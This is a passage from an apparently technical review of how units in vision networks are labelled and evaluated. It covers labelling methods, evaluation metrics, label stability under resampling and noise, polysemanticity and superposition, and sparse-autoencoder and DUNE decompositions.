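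Part of the rise in IoU is automatic, because a search over longer formulas also includes the shorter ones. The formula for unit 106 ends with "NOT railing", which could reflect a real preference or a handful of photographs. Scoring the formula on photographs not used in the search would help settle this.

The concepts in these formulas still come from outlines drawn by people. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) instead uses a segmentation model, as Bau and colleagues did in 2020, but this one can outline any concept the user types in.

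### From word lists to free text

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a model called MILAN to write descriptions. They took about 20,000 units from seven networks and showed people the 15 images that most activate each unit, with the active regions marked. Three people described what each unit's regions had in common. MILAN learned from these descriptions, and for a new unit it picks the description d with the highest value of

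log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

where E is the unit's 15 images, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. The second term works against vague descriptions. If "water" has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, it scores −0.74. "Splashes of water", with 0.2 and 0.001, scores −0.23 and wins, though people are less likely to say it.

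MILAN's descriptions agreed with the human ones better than earlier labels did. On an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, their similarity in meaning to the human descriptions was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for dissection and 0.01 for the compositional formulas. But in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found that labelling every unit "depictions" would match the human descriptions better than any of the methods they compared. They attribute this to noise and disagreement among the people who wrote the descriptions. MILAN also made plain errors on unfamiliar material, such as labelling a unit "noodle dishes" when its images included brass instruments.

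*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without human descriptions or outlines. It takes the network, any collection of images, and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores how well each image matches each word. The method records the unit's average activation on each image, then picks the word whose scores best fit those activations. The best-performing measure of fit uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most and discounts words that suit many units. The method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes, while network dissection took more than four hours.

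Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy on output units, whose correct label is the name of the category. Choosing from the 1,000 ImageNet category names, CLIP-Dissect correctly labeled 95% of a ResNet-50's output units. When the labels came from Broden's concepts, it correctly labeled 58% of a scene network's output units, compared with 44% for network dissection. Hidden units have no known correct label, so raters judged the descriptions of 500 random ones and found them a good match in 65.5% of cases on average.

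The 95% also depends on the probing images, which came from ImageNet itself. The figure fell to 70.5% with Broden's images and to 46.2% with the small photographs of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs, but CLIP-Dissect still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units, so a label can name something that none of the probing images show.

Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, combines several general-purpose models. It adds close-up crops to the probing images to capture small details. A captioning model describes each of the unit's top images, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures of each candidate, and the method runs them through the network. It chooses the candidate whose pictures activate the unit strongly and resemble its top images. If a unit's top images show sharks in blue water but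 the unit responds to the water, pictures of sharks elsewhere should score poorly.

Crowd workers saw the top ten images for each of 800 units in a ResNet-50 and rated four labels per unit from 1 to 5. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67, MILAN 3.21 and network dissection 3.14. Workers chose the Describe-and-Dissect label as the best 51% of the time. In a smaller test, adding the step that uses generated pictures raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97, so most of the gain comes from the captions.

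*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a loop. It keeps a scoreboard that lists each label with the unit's average activation on generated pictures of it. In each round, a language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the label and its score are added to the scoreboard. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best labels. One unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) instead prompts vision–language models with contrasting example images, and extends the labelling to entries of sparse autoencoders and to a classifier of skin lesions.

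### When a score cannot tell "dog" from "animal"

Each of these methods looked best in its own evaluation, but the evaluations used different scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* puts 19 earlier studies into one framework so that the scores can be compared. Each image in the probing dataset has two values, the unit's activation and a label for whether the concept is present, given as a yes or no or as a probability. These values form two columns, a for the activations and c for the concept, and every evaluation is some function s(a, c). The studies differ in the function, who or what fills in column c, whether a row stands for an image or a pixel, and the choice of images.

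The usual crowd test, which shows raters the top images and asks whether the label fits, turns out to be a measure called recall: the share of the unit's active images that contain the concept. Precision is the reverse, the share of images with the concept on which the unit is active. (Some papers swap the two names.)

A small example adapted from the paper shows the problem. It has six photographs, of a brown dog, a cat, a white dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active only on the two dogs.

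| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown dog | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Recall gives "dog" and "animal" the same perfect score, because both active photographs show animals. Precision is lower for "animal" but the same for "dog" and "brown dog". Only IoU ranks the right label, "dog", above both alternatives.

Two tests generalize this. The missing-labels test randomly erases half of the "yes" entries for a unit's correct concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random "yes" entries until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations. For 12 of the 18 metrics, the table gives the share of real units whose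 score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Weighted mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
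| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Weighted mutual information is the kind of score MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use to choose labels.

Most failures come from rare concepts. If 10 images out of 10,000 show a lizard, a perfect lizard unit has an activation of 1 on those and 0 on the rest. Wrongly labeling ten other images as lizards reduces accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because the unit still matches the other 9,990 labels, while IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. Mean activation difference, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, barely changes when labels are missing. If five of the ten lizard images lose their label, the first average is still 1 and the second rises only to 0.0005.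 When concepts were present in more than a tenth of the images, every metric except recall passed the simulated extra-labels test.

A good metric must pass these tests, but a poor one could pass them too. A further experiment therefore used units whose function is known, such as output units, and checked whether each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and IoU (0.81). Recall scored 0.67. A weakness of cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations.

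The fact that IoU passed does not justify network dissection's 0.04 cut-off. In these experiments the researchers tuned the share of activations that count as "high" for each metric, whereas network dissection fixes it at 0.5%.

### Generated pictures and top images

The results matter most for methods that test labels on generated pictures. These methods use the generated pictures as the "yes" entries in column c and ordinary photographs as the "no" entries, even though some of the photographs show the concept. Column c is therefore missing labels from the start, and only metrics that are insensitive to missing labels work smoothly with it.

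*CoSy* (2024), a benchmark of this kind, uses two metrics. One is mean activation difference, and the other, listed above as inverse AUC, is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. Pictures of poodles would activate a dog unit more than nearly all control photographs would, so "poodle" could score as well as "dog". LINE's main result is an AUC of 0.97 on this benchmark for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect. LINE has a built-in advantage because, like the benchmark, it judges labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit.

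Zaigrajew and colleagues also report correlations, using another model to judge how well each image matches the label. The correlations are low throughout. On the same ResNet-50, LINE scores 0.08 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.07, but Describe-and-Dissect scores higher on both networks trained on scenes. LINE may well be the better method overall, though by less than the AUC figures suggest. One remedy for the missing labels is to measure precision on generated pictures and recall on real photographs, then combine them into an F1-score.

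Human ratings can also be improved. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had raters judge images from the whole activation range, then computed the correlation between the ratings and the unit's activations. Having three people rate every image in the dataset would cost about $600 for one label of one unit. To reduce this, they mostly showed images that strongly affect the correlation, such as those where the activation is high and a model that takes little compute predicts the concept is present. They then gave less weight to ratings of the images they had been more likely to show. This needed about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling.

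The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Among 10,000 images with 10 lizards, a single rater would report about 9 of the lizards and about 1,300 that are not there. Majority voting does not solve this problem. If 1% of images show a lizard and two of three raters see one in a given image, the probability of a lizard is only 6% by Bayes' rule. If all three see one, it is 75%. Using these probabilities instead of votes cut the cost by another factor of five, and the cost of the whole study fell from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

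The ranking of methods changed too. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", produced the best labels. Describe-and-Dissect had won when raters saw only top images. Oikarinen and Weng had developed Linear Explanations and had already evaluated it by correlation, so a comparison by another group would be useful. Still, the label people prefer for the top ten images clearly isn't always the one that best describes the unit.

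### Labelling as learning in reverse

Even a good metric only estimates how well a label fits a unit, because the probing dataset is a sample. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* treats labelling as the inverse of training. In training, an algorithm searches for a network whose output matches a given concept on the training images, whereas in labelling it searches for a concept that matches a given unit on the probing images. Like a network, a label can fit the images used to find it and fail on new ones, so the theory of when networks generalize also applies to labels.

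It requires a finite list of concepts, and probing images drawn independently from the same source as the images the label should apply to. For accuracy, the simplest metric, with probability at least 1 − δ every concept's measured score then lies within

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

of its true score, where |C| is the number of concepts and n the number of images. The winning label's true score is at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list, since the winner may have been overrated by r and the best one underrated by r.

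For IoU computed over whole images, n includes only the images where the unit is active or the concept is present. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, δ = 0.05 and 500 such images, r is 0.10, more than twice the cut-off of 0.04. Reducing r to 0.02 would take about 13,500 images. The bound allows for the worst case, so typical errors are smaller, but a score just above the cut-off is still weak evidence for a rare concept. Lengthening the list to 20,000 words, with the same 500 images, raises r only to 0.12.

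Accuracy converged fastest in the paper's simulations even though it fails both label tests, so fast convergence does not show that a metric measures the right quantity. The guarantee is also only that the winning label is nearly the best on the list, and it may still be a bad one. The guarantee does not cover images from another source, such as X-rays from a different hospital.

### Does the label survive a new sample?

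A more direct check is to collect new probing datasets and see whether the label changes. This is expensive, so the same paper uses the bootstrap. It draws images at random from the existing dataset, with repeats allowed, until the new dataset is as large as the old one, and then labels the unit again. After 100 rounds, the share of rounds in which the unit gets a given label measures that label's stability. With CLIP-Dissect, the 100 rounds added only about 30% to the running time, because the activations only have to be computed once.

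| Network | Method | Rounds won by the top label | Labels needed to cover 90% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Dissection | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Dissection | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Dissection | 27.8% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.6 |

These are averages over units. On ConvNeXt, a typical dissection label would be replaced by another in most rounds, which a single run could not show. Some of the instability is harmless, as when a unit's label switches between "signage" and "slogan".

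The paper recommends reporting a set of labels, starting with the most frequent and adding more until the set accounts for, say, 95 of the 100 rounds. If the right concept is not in the set, at least 95 rounds went wrong, which is very unlikely if each round is usually right. This argument assumes that the right concept is on the list of candidate concepts and beats the others by a clear margin. It also assumes that the rounds are independent, though they all reuse the same images. If every photograph of a snowplough in the dataset has snow in it, all 100 rounds can produce the label "snowplough" for a unit that detects snow.

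### Noise that nobody can see

Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, kept the same images but added random noise to the pixels. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.05 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and even at that level the images look unchanged. The table shows how many labels changed in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes.

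| Standard deviation of the noise | Dissection labels changed | MILAN descriptions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

Dissection labels were more stable in earlier layers. At 0.05, fewer than 1% changed in the third block of layers and 6% in the fourth. The type of noise also mattered. Shifting each value by a fixed amount, up or down at random, changed 42% of dissection labels in the last layer.

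The two columns measure slightly different things. For dissection, any new word counts as a change, even a near-synonym. For MILAN, Srivastava and colleagues counted a change when the similarity between the old and new descriptions fell below a threshold. They set that threshold by judging 500 pairs by hand, so some of the verdicts are wrong. MILAN is probably still the more fragile method, because it relies on just 15 images and a little noise can change which ones. A changed label also doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since the noise may have altered what the unit responds to, or two labels may have been nearly tied.

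### Tests to run before reporting a label

The studies above suggest checking the method first and then the individual label. The numerical thresholds are matters of judgment.

1. Run the labelling method on the network's output units, using the intended probing images and a list that includes the category names. If it often misses these, its labels for hidden units deserve no trust.
2. Set aside half the images before labelling. On that half, compute the correlation between the unit's activations and the presence of the concept, over the whole activation range.
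3. Score some rival labels on the same images: a broader one, a narrower one, and one for the colour, texture or setting that usually accompanies the concept. For "dog", these might be "animal", "poodle", "fur" and "lawn". The label should beat them all.
4. Score the same label on a few random units and random directions from the layer. If it fits them nearly as well, it says little about this unit.
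5. Repeat the labelling on 100 resampled datasets, and again with noise of standard deviation 0.02. If the winner changes in more than about one run in ten, report the set of winners instead.
6. Find or generate images that separate the concept from its usual company, such as dogs indoors and lawns without dogs, and check that the activation follows the dog.

A failed check often points to a better label. If "dog" fits the unit better than "animal" at the third step, "dog" becomes the new label and is tested on fresh images in the remaining steps. If "dog OR car" fits better than either word alone, the unit may not stand for one thing, and no single-word label will pass the checks.

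## How often a unit stands for one thing

Some units respond to both dogs and cars, or to other things with no obvious connection. How common these units are depends on what counts as standing for one thing, and researchers have used three criteria. A unit may count if it matches a labelled concept, if people can predict when it is active, or if everything that activates it does so for the same reason. A unit can meet one criterion and fail the others.

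### Three criteria applied to one unit

Suppose that a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, half of which show cats and half cars, and that cats and cars each cover 20,000 pixels in the dataset. For either concept, the two regions share 2,500 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,500 = 22,500, so

IoU = 2,500 / 22,500 ≈ 0.11

If 2,600 of the unit's active pixels show cats and 2,400 show cars, the scores are 0.116 and 0.106. Both are well above the cut-off of 0.04, but network dissection gives the unit only one label, so it counts as a cat detector. Even "cat OR car" scores only 0.125 (5,000 / 40,000), so someone comparing the scores could easily dismiss the cars as a detail.

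Participants would do well on a forced-choice test of the same unit. Its nine strongly activating reference images would almost certainly include both cats and cars, so a participant would pick a new photograph of a car as strongly activating too. A score near 100% would show that people can predict the unit's strong responses, but not that those responses have one cause.

Other units have one cause but fail the other two criteria. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in the early layers of GoogLeNet (which the paper calls InceptionV1) that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. These units seem to help the network find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Broden has no label for this pattern, and the units puzzled the researchers at first.

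Showing that a unit responds to only one thing takes a lot of evidence. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for a family of curve detectors in the same network. The optimized images show curves. Photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle, while those that activate it moderately tend to contain imperfect curves or curves at slightly different angles. Artificial curves activate the unit, but straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly. Rotating a photograph lowers one unit's activation and raises that of the unit for the next angle. The incoming weights form a recognizable procedure for detecting curves, later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors' output as expected, and weights set by hand according to this procedure reproduce much of the units' behaviour. Olah and colleagues still can't rule out that a unit also responds to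 something else in rare cases.

### What counts as one thing

Unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer 4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The optimized images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate patterns, rather than one property they all share, such as a pair of shiny round spots. Olah and colleagues therefore consider the unit polysemantic.

A unit that responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right is multifaceted, meaning that it responds to several different cases. Earlier layers detect the two directions in separate units, which inhibit each other, and this unit, in a later layer, responds to both. A polysemantic unit, such as unit 55, is a multifaceted one whose cases are unrelated. No formula determines whether cases are unrelated, and someone could reasonably say that unit 55 responds to two things, cats and cars, rather than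 three.

Units in CLIP make it harder to decide what counts as one thing. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units that respond to one subject in very different forms. Some respond to emotions or regions of the world, and a well-known one responds to Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and written text. Because a drawing of Spider-Man looks nothing like his printed name, a criterion based on appearance would call this unit polysemantic, while one based on meaning would not.

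Goh and colleagues found that some units behave differently at medium and strong activations. The photographs that activate such a unit most strongly might show one thing, while most of the photographs that activate it show another. Zimmermann and colleagues saw no separate cluster of strong activations in the units they inspected in 2023, so such units may be more common in some models than in others.

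### The published rates

The table lists rates that people might quote as the share of units that stand for one thing. All but the last two rows are for versions of AlexNet from 2014 to 2017.

| Study | Network and layer | Criterion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet (scenes), conv5 | Raters accept a person's phrase for the unit | 194 of 256 units (76%) |
| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet (scenes), conv2 | Same | 126 of 256 units (49%) |
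| Zhou and colleagues | AlexNet (scenes), conv5 after pooling | The top image regions share a kind of object | 141 of 256 units (55%) |
| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet (scenes), conv5 | Raters accept the dissection label | About 138 of 256 units (54%) |
| MIT CSAIL | AlexNet (scenes), conv5 | IoU of at least 0.04 | 99 of 256 units (39%) |
| MIT CSAIL | AlexNet, conv4 after a random rotation | Same | 49 of 384 directions (13%) |
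| Oikarinen and Weng | ResNets, hidden layers | Raters find the CLIP-Dissect label a good match | 65.5% of ratings |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Nine models, random units | People pick the photograph with the higher activation | About 80% of trials |

For essentially the same layer of the same kind of network, the rate at which units stand for one thing ranges from 39% to 76%, depending on the criterion. These figures can't be meaningfully averaged, because some are shares of units and others are shares of ratings or trials, in which a partly understood unit counts partially. Some also depend on a fixed list of concepts, and most concern only the strongest activations. Units also fail these criteria for different reasons. Among the 115 units in which Zhou and colleagues found no object, some may respond to several things and others to a single texture.

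A unit that responds to both cats and cars could pass any of these tests, so none of these figures measures how many units are monosemantic. Olah and colleagues probably looked most closely for other things that activate a unit, but they give no rate. After what they describe as thousands of hours of studying single units, they believe that units, or in some cases other directions in activation space, are typically understandable, but they also say that networks often contain polysemantic units.

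Gale and colleagues were much more negative in 2020, concluding that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They used measures from signal detection to test units that others had described as object detectors. The hit rate is the share of photographs with the object that activate the unit, and the false-alarm rate is the share of photographs without the object that activate it. The units had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates.

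Bau and colleagues' airplane unit distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, but that figure gives equal weight to photographs with and without airplanes. Suppose that only 50 of 50,000 photographs show airplanes and that the unit errs on 14.4% of each group. It would then activate on about 43 photographs of airplanes and about 7,200 others, so more than 99% of the photographs that activate it would show something else. A higher threshold would prevent many of these false positives but would also miss more airplanes.

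Gale and colleagues' results are strong evidence against calling such a unit an airplane detector, but weaker evidence that the unit is polysemantic. A unit that responds only to wings would give false alarms on birds, even though it stands for one thing. A network also doesn't need any single unit to recognize airplanes reliably, because the next layer can combine many imperfect clues.

### Why units respond to several things

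GoogLeNet's handling of cars suggests one reason a unit may respond to more than one thing. Olah and colleagues found a unit in layer 4c that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no unit devoted to cars, and the car unit feeds into several units that mainly detect dogs. These units don't mix cars and dogs because the network can't tell them apart, since it had already separated them in the layer before. The mixing is a case of superposition, which they think saves units for more important tasks.

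A small example shows how it can work. Suppose that a layer has only two units, u₁ and u₂, and has to pass on three features. A spaniel gives the activations (1, 0), a terrier gives (0, 1), and a car gives (1, 1). Both units are polysemantic, since each responds to a breed of dog and to cars. The next layer can nevertheless recover all three features:

spaniel = max(0, u₁ − u₂)

terrier = max(0, u₂ − u₁)

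car = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1)

Suppose one unit responds to spaniels and cars, and another to terriers and cars. If only one of the three is present, the two activations together identify it. But a spaniel beside a terrier gives (1, 1), the same as a car, so sharing units works well only if the features that share them rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features and found this kind of sharing when each feature was rarely present. Real layers can represent many more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

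Polysemantic units have other explanations. Features in a transformer's residual stream need not line up with units, as Barez and colleagues point out. Two features might also end up on the same unit by accident early in training and stay there because this does little harm. Sometimes a unit only looks mixed to the observer, as with the spoon among the fur unit's top photographs.

Some concepts may not correspond to directions at all. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite work suggesting that concepts can interact or need several dimensions each. If a concept needs several dimensions, a single direction would capture only part of it.

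If units stand for more than one thing mainly because the network has too few of them, wider layers should have clearer units. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer greatly increased the number of concepts its units matched, but in the 2023 forced-choice study, people found units in larger models no easier to predict. Neither result settles the question, because a larger network may use the extra units to learn more features.

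### Looking for better directions

Some directions, or combinations of units, may be clearer than any single unit. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tried to find such directions automatically with standard statistical methods. They first built an artificial layer of 28 striped filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase, so they knew which properties the methods should find. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals in a mixture, recovered all three. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variation, missed the angle. Independent component analysis also found the properties they expected in GoogLeNet's first two layers. They warn, though, that people interpreting the resulting images are more likely to notice properties they already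 have in mind.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared directions with single units in an early layer of a ResNet-50. They grouped images by the whole layer's activations with K-means and took the centre of each group as a direction. They then used a model of visual similarity to score how alike each direction's top five images looked. The K-means directions scored higher than both the layer's 256 units and entries from a sparse autoencoder. The advantage was largest when the comparison used only colour and smallest when it used the objects' categories.

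This result has two weaknesses. Klindt and colleagues' similarity measure agreed reasonably well with human answers only in early layers, where units like unit 55 are not the main problem. The comparison also favors K-means, because the top images of a K-means direction tend to have similar activations across the whole layer, whereas the top images of a unit need to share only a high activation of that unit. The K-means groups therefore look more coherent, as expected, but this doesn't show that the network uses those directions.

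### A score for monosemanticity

Sparse autoencoders have become the usual way to look for directions, and a typical dictionary has thousands of entries, too many to judge by eye. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score for single units and entries that is high when the images that activate them are similar:

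MS = Σ wₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ wₙₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images in a large collection. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m comes from a separate model, usually DINOv2. The weight wₙₘ is the product of the two images' activations, rescaled so that the unit's lowest activation is 0 and its highest is 1. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but the paper describes a weighted average, which would divide by the sum of the weights. Dividing by the number of pairs would also prevent an entry that is active on few images from scoring close to 1, and many such entries do.

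Suppose that an entry has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of parrots, 0.5 on a photograph of a ruler, and 0 on everything else. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, then

MS = (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.48

If the activation for the ruler were only 0.1, the score would rise to 0.75.

To test the score, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of 16 top images and asked in which set the images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs and took the majority. People chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose from about 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to over 93% when they differed by more than 0.8. Many pairs of entries within one dictionary differ by 0.2 or less, and for such pairs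 agreement was at most about two in three. So the score is fairly good at separating clear entries from muddled ones, but not at ranking entries with similar scores.

Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on several layers of a CLIP model. The original units scored 0.01 on average, and the dictionary entries averaged between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the type and size of the dictionary. The best entries scored close to 1. Even when a dictionary had only as many entries as the layer had units, about 90% of its entries scored higher than the original units. This suggests that some of the mixing comes from looking along the wrong directions, not only from having too few units.

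However, much of the gap may come from how the score works. A CLIP unit's activations can be positive or negative, and after rescaling, most photographs probably end up near the middle of the range. Every pair then has a similar weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of two random photographs, whatever the unit responds to. The results fit this explanation. The original units in each layer had nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. When CLIP judged the similarity instead of DINOv2, they all scored about 0.48, and the entries averaged only 0.52 to 0.63. The score is informative about entries that are inactive on most images, but it is very weak evidence of whether an ordinary CLIP unit is polysemantic.

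### Splitting a unit without changing the model

An autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations only approximately, so an explanation in terms of the autoencoder's entries applies to a slightly different model. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting each unit into parts that add up exactly to the original unit.

Their method first finds the image positions or patches that activate a unit most. For each of these, it calculates how much every unit in the layer below contributed, by multiplying that unit's activation by the weight connecting the two. It then groups the cases with similar contributions, using an algorithm that also chooses the number of groups, and splits the unit into parts, one for each group. If a lower unit contributes clearly more to one group than to the others, that group's part receives the whole weight from it. Otherwise, the parts share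 the weight equally.

For example, a unit might add up the activations of four lower units, for whiskers, fur, headlights and edges, with a weight of 1 for each. Suppose the groups are cats and cars. The cat part gets the weights for whiskers and fur, the car part gets the weight for headlights, and each gets half the weight for edges. A photograph of a cat with activations of 2 for whiskers, 1 for fur, 0 for headlights and 2 for edges gives 5 in the original unit. It gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 in the cat part and 0 + 1 = 1 in the car part, which add up to 5. Since the parts' weights sum to the original weights, the two totals add up to the original total for every image.

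Bağcı and colleagues compared their parts with other methods on the last layer of a DINOv2 model. In the table, coherence measures how similar the top images are in the model's representation. Prediction measures how well a single concept predicts the activations over the whole probing dataset. Accuracy is the model's ImageNet accuracy when the reconstructed activations replace the originals.

| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy |
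|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 52.1 | 30.2 | 82.1% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The type of autoencoder matters. The plain and JumpReLU versions had less coherent top images than the units they were meant to improve on. DUNE scored best on both coherence and prediction, and preserved the model's accuracy. The prediction score is more convincing because it covers the whole activation range. When three AI models judged the top images instead, DUNE came second to a form of matrix factorization that lowered the model's accuracy to 78.3%.

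DUNE assumes that different concepts reach a unit through different units below. This holds for cars in GoogLeNet, which have their own unit in layer 4c before a later layer mixes them with dogs. If the lower units are polysemantic, cats and cars may arrive through the same ones, and the method can't separate them. DUNE might also split a unit that stands only for dogs, because dogs' heads facing left and right reach it through different units, so the number of parts is not a count of unrelated concepts.

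The parts are also less convenient than dictionary entries in some ways. They are active to some degree on most images, as the car part is on the cat, and they can have negative activations. Because DUNE splits each unit separately, parts of different units may respond to the same concept. Merging the duplicates would lose the exact match with the original model. So far, DUNE works on linear layers and on convolutions that process one position at a time.

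### How far to trust a dictionary entry

Dictionary entries that are active on few images tend to be clearer, but a dictionary with few active entries per image reconstructs the layer less well. When Pach and colleagues allowed about 50 active entries per image, the reconstruction captured 75% of the variation in the activations, and the entries' average monosemanticity score was 0.07. With only one active entry per image, the score rose to 0.37, but the reconstruction captured just 31% of the variation. The part left out may affect what the model does, so even a set of very clear entries can give an incomplete account of the layer.

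A different training run may also produce a different dictionary. Bağcı and colleagues trained each autoencoder three times on the same data, matched the directions between runs, and measured their similarity. The best autoencoder, a version designed for stability, reached 87%, and DUNE reached 92%. But DUNE has no random starting point, so its runs tested only whether the grouping was consistent. An entry for lamps that appears in one run but not the next is weak evidence that the model itself has a lamp feature. Retraining with another random seed to check this takes little effort compared with studying an entry in detail.

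Entries can also remain polysemantic. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models and found that the entries with the largest share of activation were harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicated one another. In a typical dictionary with thousands of entries, the ten most frequently active accounted for about 8% of the total activation on an input, and in some dictionaries for more than 30%. Averaging interpretability over all entries gives these the same weight as entries that are almost never active, so it can make a dictionary look easier to interpret than it is in use.

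Zhang and Wang did not test vision models, where some evidence suggests that duplication is less of a problem. In one of Pach and colleagues' CLIP dictionaries, only 20 of about 75 million pairs of entries had more than half of their combined top images in common. However, that comparison would not detect two entries whose top images are different photographs of the same concept.

Chiaburu and colleagues measured how interpretable vision autoencoders are. They trained three types on image patches from three datasets, using three vision models, for 27 combinations in all. To score an autoencoder entry, they divided each of its top photographs into a grid of 16 squares and had an AI model describe each square. They then gave a language model the descriptions and activations for five photographs. It generated a hypothesis about what the entry responds to and used it to predict the activations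 in ten other photographs, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The entry's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The reconstructions captured 89% to 99% of the variation in the patches, but the average correlation was never higher than 0.43, and in one case was only 0.02. Monosemanticity scores were also very low, between 0.0004 and 0.11. The autoencoders ranked differently on the two measures, so one chosen by a single measure may do poorly on another. The combination with the highest average correlation, 0.43, had a monosemanticity score of 0.001, while the one with the highest monosemanticity score had a correlation of 0.16.

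The autoencoders are not the only cause of this. A language model that reads only descriptions of squares can't detect a pattern that the descriptions omit, and an object may extend over several squares. In a survey of 16 people, the method's scores correlated with human ones at 0.62, but the survey covered only two entries, one for branches and one for water. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. In the plain autoencoders, about half of all entries were active at once, so the activations were not very sparse. The main comparison also omits the models' original units, so it doesn't show whether the entries are clearer than those units. It does show that good reconstruction is no evidence that the entries are interpretable.

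### Deciding about a particular unit

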